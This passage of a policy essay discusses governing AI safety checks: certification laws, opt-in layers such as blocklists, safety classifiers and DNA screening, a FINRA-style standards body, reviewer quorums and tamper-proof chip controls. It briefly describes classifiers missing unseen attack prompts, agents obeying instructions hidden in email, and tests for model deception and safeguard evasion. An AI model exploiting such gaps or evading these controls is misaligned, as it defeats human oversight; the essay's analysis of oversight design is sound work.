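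This is a clever incentive, and it would probably work best with many certifiers of similar size. If one certified most of the frontier companies, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits on the same day, so a commission might hesitate. The penalty also comes only after somebody has discovered the negligence, perhaps because people have been hurt. To keep certifiers independent, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who come from the industry.

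Developers could choose whether to join, but somebody who lost $50,000 to a fraudster using a certified model would lose the right to sue the developer without having agreed to the exchange. Ball considers limiting the protection to incidents that cause, say, less than $500 million in property damage. Victims of a larger disaster could then still sue, but the person who lost $50,000 could not.

### What happened to the bills

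California's SB 813 started out close to Ball's plan. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025) describes the May 2025 version, which would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing showed otherwise. This was weaker than Ball's full protection but within the range of variations Ball suggested. The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom planned to bring back a revised version with a different kind of legal protection.

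By January 2026, the bill no longer gave certified developers any protection in court. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a state commission that would designate the "independent verification organizations" that certify them. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also opposed it.

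In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reported the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. The Chamber also asked whether supposedly voluntary standards would function as "de facto regulatory benchmarks".

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, after the bill had changed considerably. The final summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes no separate commission. A state agency must set up the selection of verification organisations by 1 January 2028, with advice from working groups. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls and systems that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).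 BSA, a software trade association, had warned that SB 813 could pull California away from international standards, but acknowledged that the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable.

Other states took up parts of the idea:

- **Connecticut** will run a voluntary pilot from 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that it will last four years, and that companies can earn seals of approval from auditors accredited by the state. The same law has a separate voluntary safe harbour for businesses that use AI and get approval from the consumer protection department, as Mondaq's *Connecticut enacts comprehensive AI legislation* describes.
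- **Virginia** considered licensing verification organisations, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The law it passed only ordered a study of whether this was feasible, which the Virginia General Assembly wanted by 1 November 2026.
- **Ohio** legislators introduced a licensing bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*.

Meanwhile, Illinois made third-party audits compulsory for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In July, DLA Piper (2026) described the state's law as the only American AI law with such a requirement. The June draft of the federal Great American AI Act would have made every large frontier developer hire a licensed verification organisation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The draft included a liability shield, but it protected the verification organisations, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

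| Plan | Does a developer have to take part? | Legal benefit for a certified developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal, 2025 | No | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others |
| California's SB 813, May 2025 | No | Courts presume reasonable care |
| California's SB 813, as signed | No | None |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | None in the pilot, which offers a seal of approval |
| Illinois law | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | None, since the audit is a duty |
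| Federal draft, June 2026 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | None, since the shield covers the verifiers |

Legislators have kept Ball's certifiers but mostly dropped the legal protection that was meant to persuade developers to use them. The Californian scheme may still attract some developers, because hospitals and banks prefer certified suppliers. But no state has yet tested whether legal protection would bring frontier companies into a voluntary scheme, and the FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory instead.

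### Email blocklists

Email has the longest record of any system like this. Paul Vixie, an internet engineer, started the first widely used blocklist in 1997, and hundreds more followed. Each lists internet addresses that have sent spam or look likely to.

When a computer at the address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message, the receiving mail server reverses the order of the numbers, adds the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result, as a browser looks up a website. The server gets an answer only if the address is on the list. Every list uses the same published format, so an administrator can switch to another list by editing one line.

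The administrator also decides how the server treats a listing. Some servers reject any message from a listed sender, while others add points to the message's score for each listing. If each listing adds two points and the server rejects messages at five, one list's mistake won't block a sender by itself, but three listings will.

In 2006 Anirudh Ramachandran and Nick Feamster found that about 80% of the spam they had collected came from addresses on at least one of eight email blocklists. The figure is old and doesn't measure how much legitimate mail the lists blocked, but it is good evidence that an optional layer can work without a law or a single operator.

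The blocklist ORDB shows both the danger of relying on someone else's list and the value of being able to stop using it. It closed in December 2006, but many administrators never removed it from their settings. In March 2008 it began returning every address as listed, and servers that still used it rejected all their incoming mail. Administrators could fix this in minutes by deleting one line. If the law had required them to use ORDB, they would have had to wait for its operators to fix it.

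Senders have much less choice than receivers. A business on a popular blocklist can't opt out of it, and many of its messages won't arrive. The marketing company e360 sued the blocklist operator Spamhaus in 2006 and won $11.7 million by default after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. In 2011 an appeals court reduced the award to $3, mostly because e360 had poor evidence of its losses. The ruling probably still discouraged other senders from suing.

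### Bluesky's labels

The social network Bluesky opened its moderation to outsiders in March 2024. Anyone can run a labelling service that attaches signed labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and accounts. Users can subscribe to up to 20 services and choose, for each type of label, whether the app hides the post, shows a warning or does nothing.

Users of Bluesky's official app can't turn off the company's own labelling service, but other companies can build apps for the same network and make different choices. When Bluesky blocked its app in Mississippi in August 2025 over an age-verification law, it pointed out that the decision didn't bind other apps.

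There is little published evidence on whether the labels reduce harm. They can spare someone from seeing threats or insults, but if a post falsely accuses that person or gives out their home address, hiding it from them doesn't help, because everyone who doesn't subscribe to the service can still read it.

### Free safety classifiers

How well free safety classifiers work depends heavily on whether they have seen similar requests before.

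In November 2025 the researcher Richard Young published a test of ten free classifiers on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91% on prompts from public test collections and only 33.8% on new ones. For IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, that gap was only 6.5 percentage points. Two of the ten classifiers sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the request.

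A developer who chose by the main reported score would therefore have picked a classifier that missed most new attacks. Freedom to choose a classifier is of limited use without independent tests on prompts that the classifiers' makers haven't seen. Somebody has to pay for those tests and keep replacing the prompts, because published prompts soon end up in the training data for the next classifier.

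OpenAI's free classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, applies each developer's own policy, so a children's app and a medical service can use the same model with different rules. In OpenAI's own test in October 2025, the larger version applied several policies at once and made no errors on about 46% of test items, slightly better than the much bigger GPT-5 at about 43%.

These tests are about a year old, and newer classifiers may do better. Even a mediocre classifier can be worth having if it protects the person who installs it. A shop might use one to stop its customer-service agent from obeying instructions hidden in an email. If the classifier blocks too many real customers, the shop can adjust or replace it.

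### DNA-synthesis screening

DNA synthesis is the best test of whether optional layers can protect strangers. Researchers can order custom DNA online, and the companies that make it could in principle supply parts of a dangerous virus. Many companies therefore compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, an expert reviews the order and may ask the customer what it is for.

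Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium promise to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The consortium began in 2009 and says its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary scheme, because screening costs members money and sometimes loses them customers.

Small DNA companies no longer have to pay for screening software, though they still need experts to examine the orders it flags. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation based in Switzerland, offers an open-source screening tool called the Common Mechanism. SecureDNA, another non-profit service, encrypts the comparison between an order and its list of dangerous sequences, so that SecureDNA doesn't see the order and the DNA company doesn't see the list.

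The quality of the screening is more worrying than its coverage. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. A competent attacker might know how to disguise an order this way, even if an ordinary customer might not.

In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported another gap. They had used AI to redesign toxins so that the DNA looked different but the protein might still work, and many of the designs got past screening software. They told the software's makers confidentially before publishing. After updates, the tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Independent toolmakers can evidently fix a shared weakness together without handing the job to one company.

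Governments have moved slowly towards making screening compulsory. A US framework from 2024 would have required researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed legal duties for DNA companies in December 2025, as part of its Biotech Act.

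### Dangerous users and the weakest provider

Optional safety layers can work against attackers if the potential victims or the suppliers opt in, even though attackers won't opt in to a layer that stops them. For example, mail server owners adopted blocklists without spammers' agreement, and each server that used them was better protected whatever other owners decided.

Suppliers are harder to organise, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't check. If 19 out of 20 DNA companies screen perfectly, an attacker who tries them in random order will be refused 9.5 times on average before reaching the one that doesn't. If each refusal has a 20% chance of leading to a police report, the attacker has only about a 25% chance of getting the DNA without being reported.

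That would be a strong deterrent if the attacker didn't know which companies skip screening. An attacker who knows can go straight to one of them and face no risk. Public lists of companies that screen help honest buyers, but they also help attackers work out which ones don't. Optional screening by suppliers therefore works best when refusals lead to reports and the companies outside the scheme are few and hard to find.

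The AI provider with the weakest safeguards is easy to find. Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download and refused none of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, so better classifiers at other companies won't stop anyone who knows about it. Those classifiers still stop careless or impulsive people, and they may also delay skilled people in dangerous areas where open models are further behind closed ones.

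### How optional layers become compulsory

An optional layer can also become so successful that it is effectively compulsory. This happened with email authentication. For years, senders could choose whether to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three open standards that help a receiver check whether a message comes from the domain it claims. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from anyone who sent large volumes of mail to their users, which for Gmail meant more than 5,000 messages a day.

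Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% in 2024, a drop of 265 billion messages. This was a gain, but it doesn't measure how much fraud was prevented, because criminals can authenticate mail from domains they own. No company controls the authentication standards, and senders can use free software to comply with them. But Google decides what happens to mail that fails authentication, and a business that wants to reach Gmail users has to accept its decision.

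Something similar may happen to AI audits in California. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the new laws as a first step towards an ecosystem with "more required or expected audits". Insurers and large customers could start asking for a certificate before any law requires one. OpenAI supports both Californian laws and also wants compulsory federal assessments, so at least one large developer wants to go beyond the voluntary stage.

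It isn't always bad when an optional standard becomes compulsory in practice, because people can test it and find its mistakes before anyone has to follow it. The risk to competition depends on what becomes compulsory. If customers demand that a supplier meet an open standard, and any competent auditor can confirm it, the supplier can still choose among auditors. If they demand one company's certificate, or a score from one company's classifier, that company controls access to those customers even though no law requires the layer.

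### Where opt-in is enough

Opt-in layers are enough for most harms that fall on the person or business that installs them, such as an agent that overspends, instructions hidden in an email, spam, and unwanted posts. The user suffers the consequences of a bad choice and can correct it. Makers should still switch basic protections on by default, because many people never open the settings. Parents or employers will sometimes have to choose for others.

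Optional safety layers can also reduce harm from attackers when each target can defend itself, as mail servers do. This covers a good deal of ordinary cybercrime, but not all of it. Patients can't opt in to better security at their hospital, so they depend on its managers, who may face little penalty for neglecting security.

Opt-in layers are not enough against a pandemic or a frontier model that escapes during a test, because the victims can't protect themselves by installing anything. Voluntary work is still valuable because it builds and tests the tools that a compulsory rule would need. For DNA screening, those tools already exist and have been tested. A legal duty to screen would cost the companies that already do it fairly little, and would mostly affect those that don't, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

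## How could a compulsory safety layer be governed so that no company controls it?

A compulsory safety layer stays out of one company's control only if different bodies write its rules, run the checks, keep the keys or lists, and hear appeals. Those bodies also need money and information that no company can cut off. Nobody has built such an arrangement for AI yet, but parts of it exist in finance, accounting and the internet's address system. Each of these parts adds expense, delay or inconsistency.

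### Who could hold each power

| Power | Who could hold it | What dividing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | A legislature chooses which harms matter, and a standards board turns that into tests | The board ends up making policy in the details |
| Running the check | Several licensed evaluators, or government examiners | More people handle unreleased models, and some work gets repeated |
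| Keeping the key or list | Several public bodies that must act together | Changes take longer, and a lost key or absent member can stop them |
| Hearing appeals | A tribunal with technical staff, then the courts | Final decisions take longer, and secret evidence is hard to contest |

Rule-writing needs two bodies because a legislature can't revise a test's virology questions every three months. It can ban the release of any model that gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, and leave the test to a board. But if the board sets a pass mark that every open-weight model fails, it has banned open-weight models without a legislative vote. The law could reserve decisions of that size for the legislature.

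It is hard to choose where to host the model for the check. If five evaluators each hold a copy, a thief could steal it from any of them. If they all work on the developer's servers, the developer may see the questions and train its next model to pass them. A secure public testing site would avoid both problems, but somebody would have to pay for it and guard it.

Dividing the powers among federal agencies would achieve less than it seems to. Gadinis (2026) points out in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June. If the Commerce Department wrote the rules and the National Security Agency ran the tests, both would answer to the White House. Sharing the powers with courts, state governments, foreign governments and private bodies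 would avoid this problem, because they don't. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the general constitutional case for spreading power over AI in this way, drawing on the separation of powers and federalism.

### Hassabis's standards body

Most of the recent American debate has been about a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, suggests that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that most American brokerage firms must join and pay for. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

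The AI version would develop in stages:

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether it is open or closed. Other models are exempt.
2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily share them up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous abilities in computer security and biology, for deception and for attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with the tests that affect national security.
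3. The body at first consults the developers about the tests. Later it builds its own, which developers haven't seen, and encourages outside auditors to help.
4. Once the process has proved reliable, a frontier model must pass before its developer can deploy it in the US.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier companies if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he wanted independent members to hold a majority and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

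The voluntary stage is a good idea, since it would expose bad tests before they could keep anyone's product off the market. It also means today's leading companies would help design the tests that newcomers would later have to pass.

In this plan one body defines the frontier, writes the tests and runs them, and the essay describes no appeal. Power is more divided under FINRA, because a firm it punishes can appeal within the organisation, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a firm that has already closed gains little from winning its appeal. An AI startup waiting to release its only model could likewise close before its appeal was decided.

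### Objections to the FINRA model

The idea attracted unusually broad support. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) reports that the heads of Microsoft and Box endorsed it, that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and that David Sacks, who has generally opposed licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation.

FINRA's own record is less encouraging. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low, and that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, since it advises firms involved in securities lawsuits,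 but it is still hard to explain why FINRA labelled no firms at all.

Dependence on industry money would probably be a bigger problem in AI than it is at FINRA, which has around 3,000 member firms. If six AI companies funded a standards body equally, any one of them could cut its budget by a sixth by leaving. A levy set by law would help, because a company couldn't withhold payment over a test result it disliked.

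Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, objects that a company that sets up its own supervisory body keeps control over what that body does and how long it lasts. Stanger's example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 to rule on content decisions and funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. Stanger thinks the FINRA model has the same flaw by design. That goes too far, because the SEC can overrule FINRA, whereas no government agency supervised the Oversight Board. The comparison has fit much better since September, when the federal supervisor disappeared.

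Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now directs the safety organisation LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. Steele (2026) similarly argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …* that self-regulatory bodies could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it.

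Kahn points out that a rule about who may sell in the US covers foreign companies that want American customers, but not a government that builds a powerful model for its own military.

### What happened after July

The plan first increased the government's role and then reduced it. In July, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Kahn explains that the SEC was the likely supervisor because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation. By mid-September, Gadinis was describing a Treasury plan in which the body would report to a Treasury official.

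A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the American reporting, attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body for AI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan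 (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody has set out its enforcement powers. By early December the companies had not announced a launch.

This version is weaker than FINRA because a lab could leave whenever it liked, while a brokerage firm can't leave FINRA and keep selling to the public. It is also more worrying, because three competitors would write the standards with nobody above them. 李 reports that the working group doesn't expect to assess Meta or most open-source developers at first, although their models could come under the standards later, and that some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry. If cloud companies or insurers started to ask for the new body's certificate, the certificate would become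 compulsory in practice for developers who had no part in writing the rules.

### Separating the money as well as the jobs

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that the composition of a board can't guarantee independence. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry ones, yet critics still worry that the public members' own interests drift over time. The article proposes splitting the work into three functions with separate funding:

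- **Specifications**, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies may pay for these.
- **Infrastructure**, meaning the shared testing tools. AI companies would pay for it through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which already runs common benchmarks.
- **Evaluation**, which public-interest institutions would carry out. The article suggests pairing RAND, which has long experience with classified research, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

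If a company funds the body that wrote a biology test it dislikes, it can threaten to pay less next year. Under this plan, its money would go only to tools that every evaluator uses, so it would have no payment to withhold from the people who wrote the test. The agreement would also tie several years of funding to model access, including to models that a company uses only internally, so that the company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

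The plan doesn't identify who would supply the neutral money. Testing tools aren't entirely neutral either, since evaluators will favour chatbots if their tools can test a chatbot but not a team of agents. Nguyen and colleagues admit that no institution has evaluated frontier models at scale, and they want early results to carry only provisional confidence. They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model on a single day. That is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's final stage, in which a model must pass a test to reach the market. A law shouldn't keep a product off the market because of a test that its own designers call provisional, unless the possible harm is very large.

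Gadinis offers a precedent for industry funding a standard-setter without controlling its decisions. Accountancy bodies set up an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards, and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to their firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has had no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

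The accounting precedent is a good model for writing the rules but a poor one for running the check. Four accounting firms still audit nearly all the largest listed companies, so an excellent standard hasn't given those companies a wide choice of auditors. The reform also took 28 years and depended on pressure from a regulator, which the labs' new body would not have.

A fully public arrangement would eliminate industry funding. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, and publish the safeguards for each level within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies with full access to models and premises. Their remit would cover national security and sensibly exclude content moderation and business decisions. Because the examiners would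 still answer to the president, the plan guards against company control better than against political pressure on companies.

### A federation founded by civil society

Stanger would change who founds the system as well as who sits on its board. Stanger wants libraries, community foundations, unions, tribal nations and congregations to found a federation of local AI services. Universities would supply technical advice but not be founders, because they increasingly depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits. The United States has about 9,000 public libraries that already share catalogues and lend to one another without a company in charge of the network.

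The design has four parts. People would have to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, while everything else stayed open. Operators could prove what software their machines were running without seeing what users did. Local organisations would run their own services and connect them through open protocols. Users could move their history to another provider, as they can with a phone number.

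Stanger gives the example of a county historical society whose AI answers questions about old deeds and newspapers, cites the folder each answer came from, and accepts corrections. The AI's charter lasts three years. If the society's board doesn't vote to renew it, the service shuts down, but the archive remains.

Stanger estimates that a founding group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each. The full system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. That is around 2% of what the largest cloud companies spend on infrastructure each year, but it is a lot for libraries to raise.

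The federation would mainly give people alternatives, which would weaken any single company's control over them. It wouldn't replace a test of frontier models, because a county library can't judge whether a new model would help someone modify a virus. The identity check for dangerous capabilities would also need an operator, which could become a chokepoint too.

Citizens could still take part in decisions that depend more on values than on expertise. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry recruited 447 people by text-message lottery to discuss investment scams that used deepfakes. Support for forcing platforms to explain their algorithms fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the tradeoffs, and nearly nine in ten backed detection and labelling of AI-generated content. A similar panel could consider how many harmless requests a classifier may block for each harmful one it stops, which each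 company now decides privately.

### Safeguards against particular abuses

Licensing several evaluators lets a developer avoid one that is slow, biased or too close to a rival. But developers will also look for the most lenient one. Ball's plan for optional certification dealt with this by punishing all of a bad certifier's clients. A compulsory scheme could instead assign evaluators at random and let each developer reject one.

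Mutual recognition means that a pass from one licensed evaluator, or one country, is accepted by the others. It keeps companies from having to repeat tests that only rich ones could afford. The EU does this for medical devices, but the system also lets one evaluator's faulty approval count in every member country. A German organisation, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. The EU later tightened its requirements for certifying bodies, but so few qualified at first that it had to postpone manufacturers' deadlines by several years. An AI scheme would need a quick way to suspend one evaluator's certificates while keeping everyone else's valid.

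Publishing the reasons for a decision makes it harder to block a company on a pretext. Stanger notes that the framework for this year's federal review went privately to a handful of companies and will not be published, so outsiders can't know the rules or check whether officials follow them. Some findings have to stay secret, because a full account of how a model helps with a weapon could help someone build one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: a public rating, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of the dangerous capability. They want these levels fixed from the start, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

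A public log would expose backdated approvals and favouritism. It could use the same tamper-evident method as web certificate logs. Each entry would list a fingerprint of the model file, the evaluator, the test version, the date and the result. The log would contain no user requests, so it would avoid the privacy problem of logging what a classifier blocks. Readers could see, for example, if an evaluator had passed 40 models from its largest client and none from anyone else, but they couldn't tell whether those results were right.

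Appeals over blocked models need a deadline, since a startup with nine months of cash can't wait a year. They also need someone who can challenge secret evidence. Some British courts use special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance. They see the secret material and argue for the person shut out of the hearing, but usually can't discuss the material with that person afterwards. A tribunal for blocked models could use them too.

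Human review of appeals against a classifier is hard to scale. In the earlier example, a classifier wrongly blocked about 100,000 of 10 million requests. If users appealed 5% of those blocks and a reviewer could handle 100 cases a day, the work would take 50 reviewer-days. At the same rates, a provider with a billion requests a day would need 5,000 reviewers. It would probably have to use a second classifier for most appeals and reserve human review for serious cases, such as an appeal from a company under attack.

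Equal access terms stop the operator of a check from charging rivals more, putting them at the back of the queue, or limiting the check to its own cloud customers. They require a published price list and a single queue. A flat fee would take a far larger share of a small developer's revenue, so fees should rise with revenue.

Expiry dates are meant to force someone to justify a check again after the original danger has passed or the technology has changed, but they often work less well than intended. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date works better if a new body reviews the evidence beforehand and publishes what the check stopped and whom it wrongly blocked.

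A public fallback operator protects against a private one that goes bankrupt, raises its price sharply or threatens to stop operating. When more than 20 British energy suppliers collapsed in 2021, the regulator moved their customers to other companies without interrupting their supply. That worked because other suppliers existed. If an AI check had only one or two operators, a public body would need its own copy of the tests and trained staff to run them. It could do a tenth of the routine work to stay in practice, which would also show whether the private operators' prices were reasonable.

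### How many reviewers should have to agree?

A quorum rule can protect against both honest mistakes and control by one company. Suppose five reviewers assess each model. Each wrongly votes to block a safe model 5% of the time and rightly votes to block a dangerous one 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the result depends on how many votes it takes to block:

| Votes needed to block | Safe models wrongly blocked | Dangerous models rightly blocked |
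|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | More than 99.99% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost none | 59.0% |

Under the three-vote rule, there are 10 ways to choose three reviewers out of five. The chance that a particular three wrongly vote to block and the other two don't is 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.011%. Multiplying by 10 gives 0.11%, and adding the chance of four or five wrong votes brings the total to 0.12%. The three-vote rule is better than a single reviewer on both counts.

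If all five reviewers make the same errors, every rule in the table wrongly blocks 5% of safe models and catches 90% of dangerous ones, which is no better than a single reviewer, and developers pay for five reviews. In practice, the reviewers' errors will partly overlap. Suppose the reviewers rely on the same test and vote identically on half of all models, and judge the other half independently. The three-vote rule then wrongly blocks 2.6% of safe models and catches 94.6% of dangerous ones. Models from different companies tend to share mistakes, so five reviewers who all use AI to grade the answers may be less independent than they look. Using different methods, such as human experts, automated attacks and inspection of the training data, would probably help more than adding a sixth reviewer of the same kind.

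The quorum also limits what a company can do by capturing reviewers. If a company controls one of the five reviewers, and that reviewer always votes to block a rival, the chance of wrongly blocking the rival's safe model rises from 0.1% to 1.4%. With two captured reviewers, it rises to 14%. If the same two always approve the company's own models, a dangerous one gets through 27% of the time, compared with under 1% when all five reviewers are honest. A company can therefore gain a lot of influence without controlling a majority of reviewers, which is a good reason to rotate them and publish how each one votes.

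The law also has to specify what happens when reviewers don't vote. Vacancies help dangerous models if a model goes on sale unless three reviewers block it, but if three must approve it first, enough vacancies will keep every new model off the market. The US Federal Election Commission needs four of its six commissioners to make most important decisions, and it had fewer than four for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020. Governments that dislike a check can disable it by leaving seats empty, so the scheme needs substitutes who fill vacancies automatically.

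### Building the rules into chips

A quorum of reviewers depends on people obeying its decision. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to make AI chips enforce one. The design, known as FlexHEG, would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a second chip called a guarantee processor.
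2. Sensors watch for attempts to open the enclosure. If someone tries, the system wipes its secrets, including the private key that it uses to sign statements. It can also blow tiny fuses that destroy the AI chip for good.
3. The guarantee processor uses the key to sign claims about what the chip has done. An outsider can verify these without trusting the owner.
4. Optionally, the processor also enforces rules. It might, for example, refuse to take part in a very large training run unless two evaluators had signed an approval.
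5. The rules can change, but only if enough of the parties named in advance authorise the update. These could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

Suppose seven states each hold a key and the chip accepts a new rule only with five valid signatures. No company or single government can then change the rules, and any three states can veto a change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that different updates could need different signatories, and that an update could alter the rules for accepting later updates. The last feature is useful, but five states could use it to let two of them approve all later changes, so a change to the quorum itself should need all seven signatures.

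Shared control of keys already works on a small scale. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the key that protects the top of the address system at two secure sites. Each site has seven volunteers from different countries who control access to the equipment, and at least three must attend before anyone can use the key. The arrangement is robust, but it can cause delays. In February 2020, staff had to postpone a signing ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled into a safe that wouldn't open.

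Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a blunter system in January 2025. Coinlive describes it as a global "soft pause" for industrial hardware. Large AI chips would keep running only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so the signatories couldn't favour one company by switching off only its rivals. In a crisis, Buterin would use the pause to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He preferred legal liability as a first step.

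Requiring all three signatures lets each body stop the world's AI by itself. It also makes accidental shutdowns likely. If each body independently misses 1% of its weekly signatures, at least one signature will be missing in about 3% of weeks, and the chance of a shutdown within a year is nearly 80%. If signatures from any three of five bodies were enough, an accidental shutdown would happen about once in 100,000 weeks. A grace period would also reduce the risk, but it would make a deliberate pause slower.

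### Who makes the chips?

A quorum controls a chip only if the manufacturer built the chip honestly. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips used outside China, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. If Nvidia kept a hidden key that could install new rules, it could change the rules without the seven states' votes. Secure Boot had a milder version of this weakness, since Linux came to depend on whichever keys PC makers had installed.

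*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore requires that the system contain no backdoors and that third parties be able to verify this. States could inspect the design and take apart randomly chosen chips. If 1% of chips had secret alterations, examining 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one chip in 10,000 did, the chance would be just 3%. A backdoor in the shared design would be present in every chip, but inspectors might not recognise it among billions of transistors.

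Inspection doesn't help if a government orders a chip company to build the next generation differently. The old quorum would still control chips already in data centres, but that would delay the effect by several years at most. Requiring the enclosure by law could also strengthen the company that first made it work. An open specification for the guarantee processor, with several manufacturers, would reduce this danger but wouldn't create new competitors to Nvidia or TSMC.

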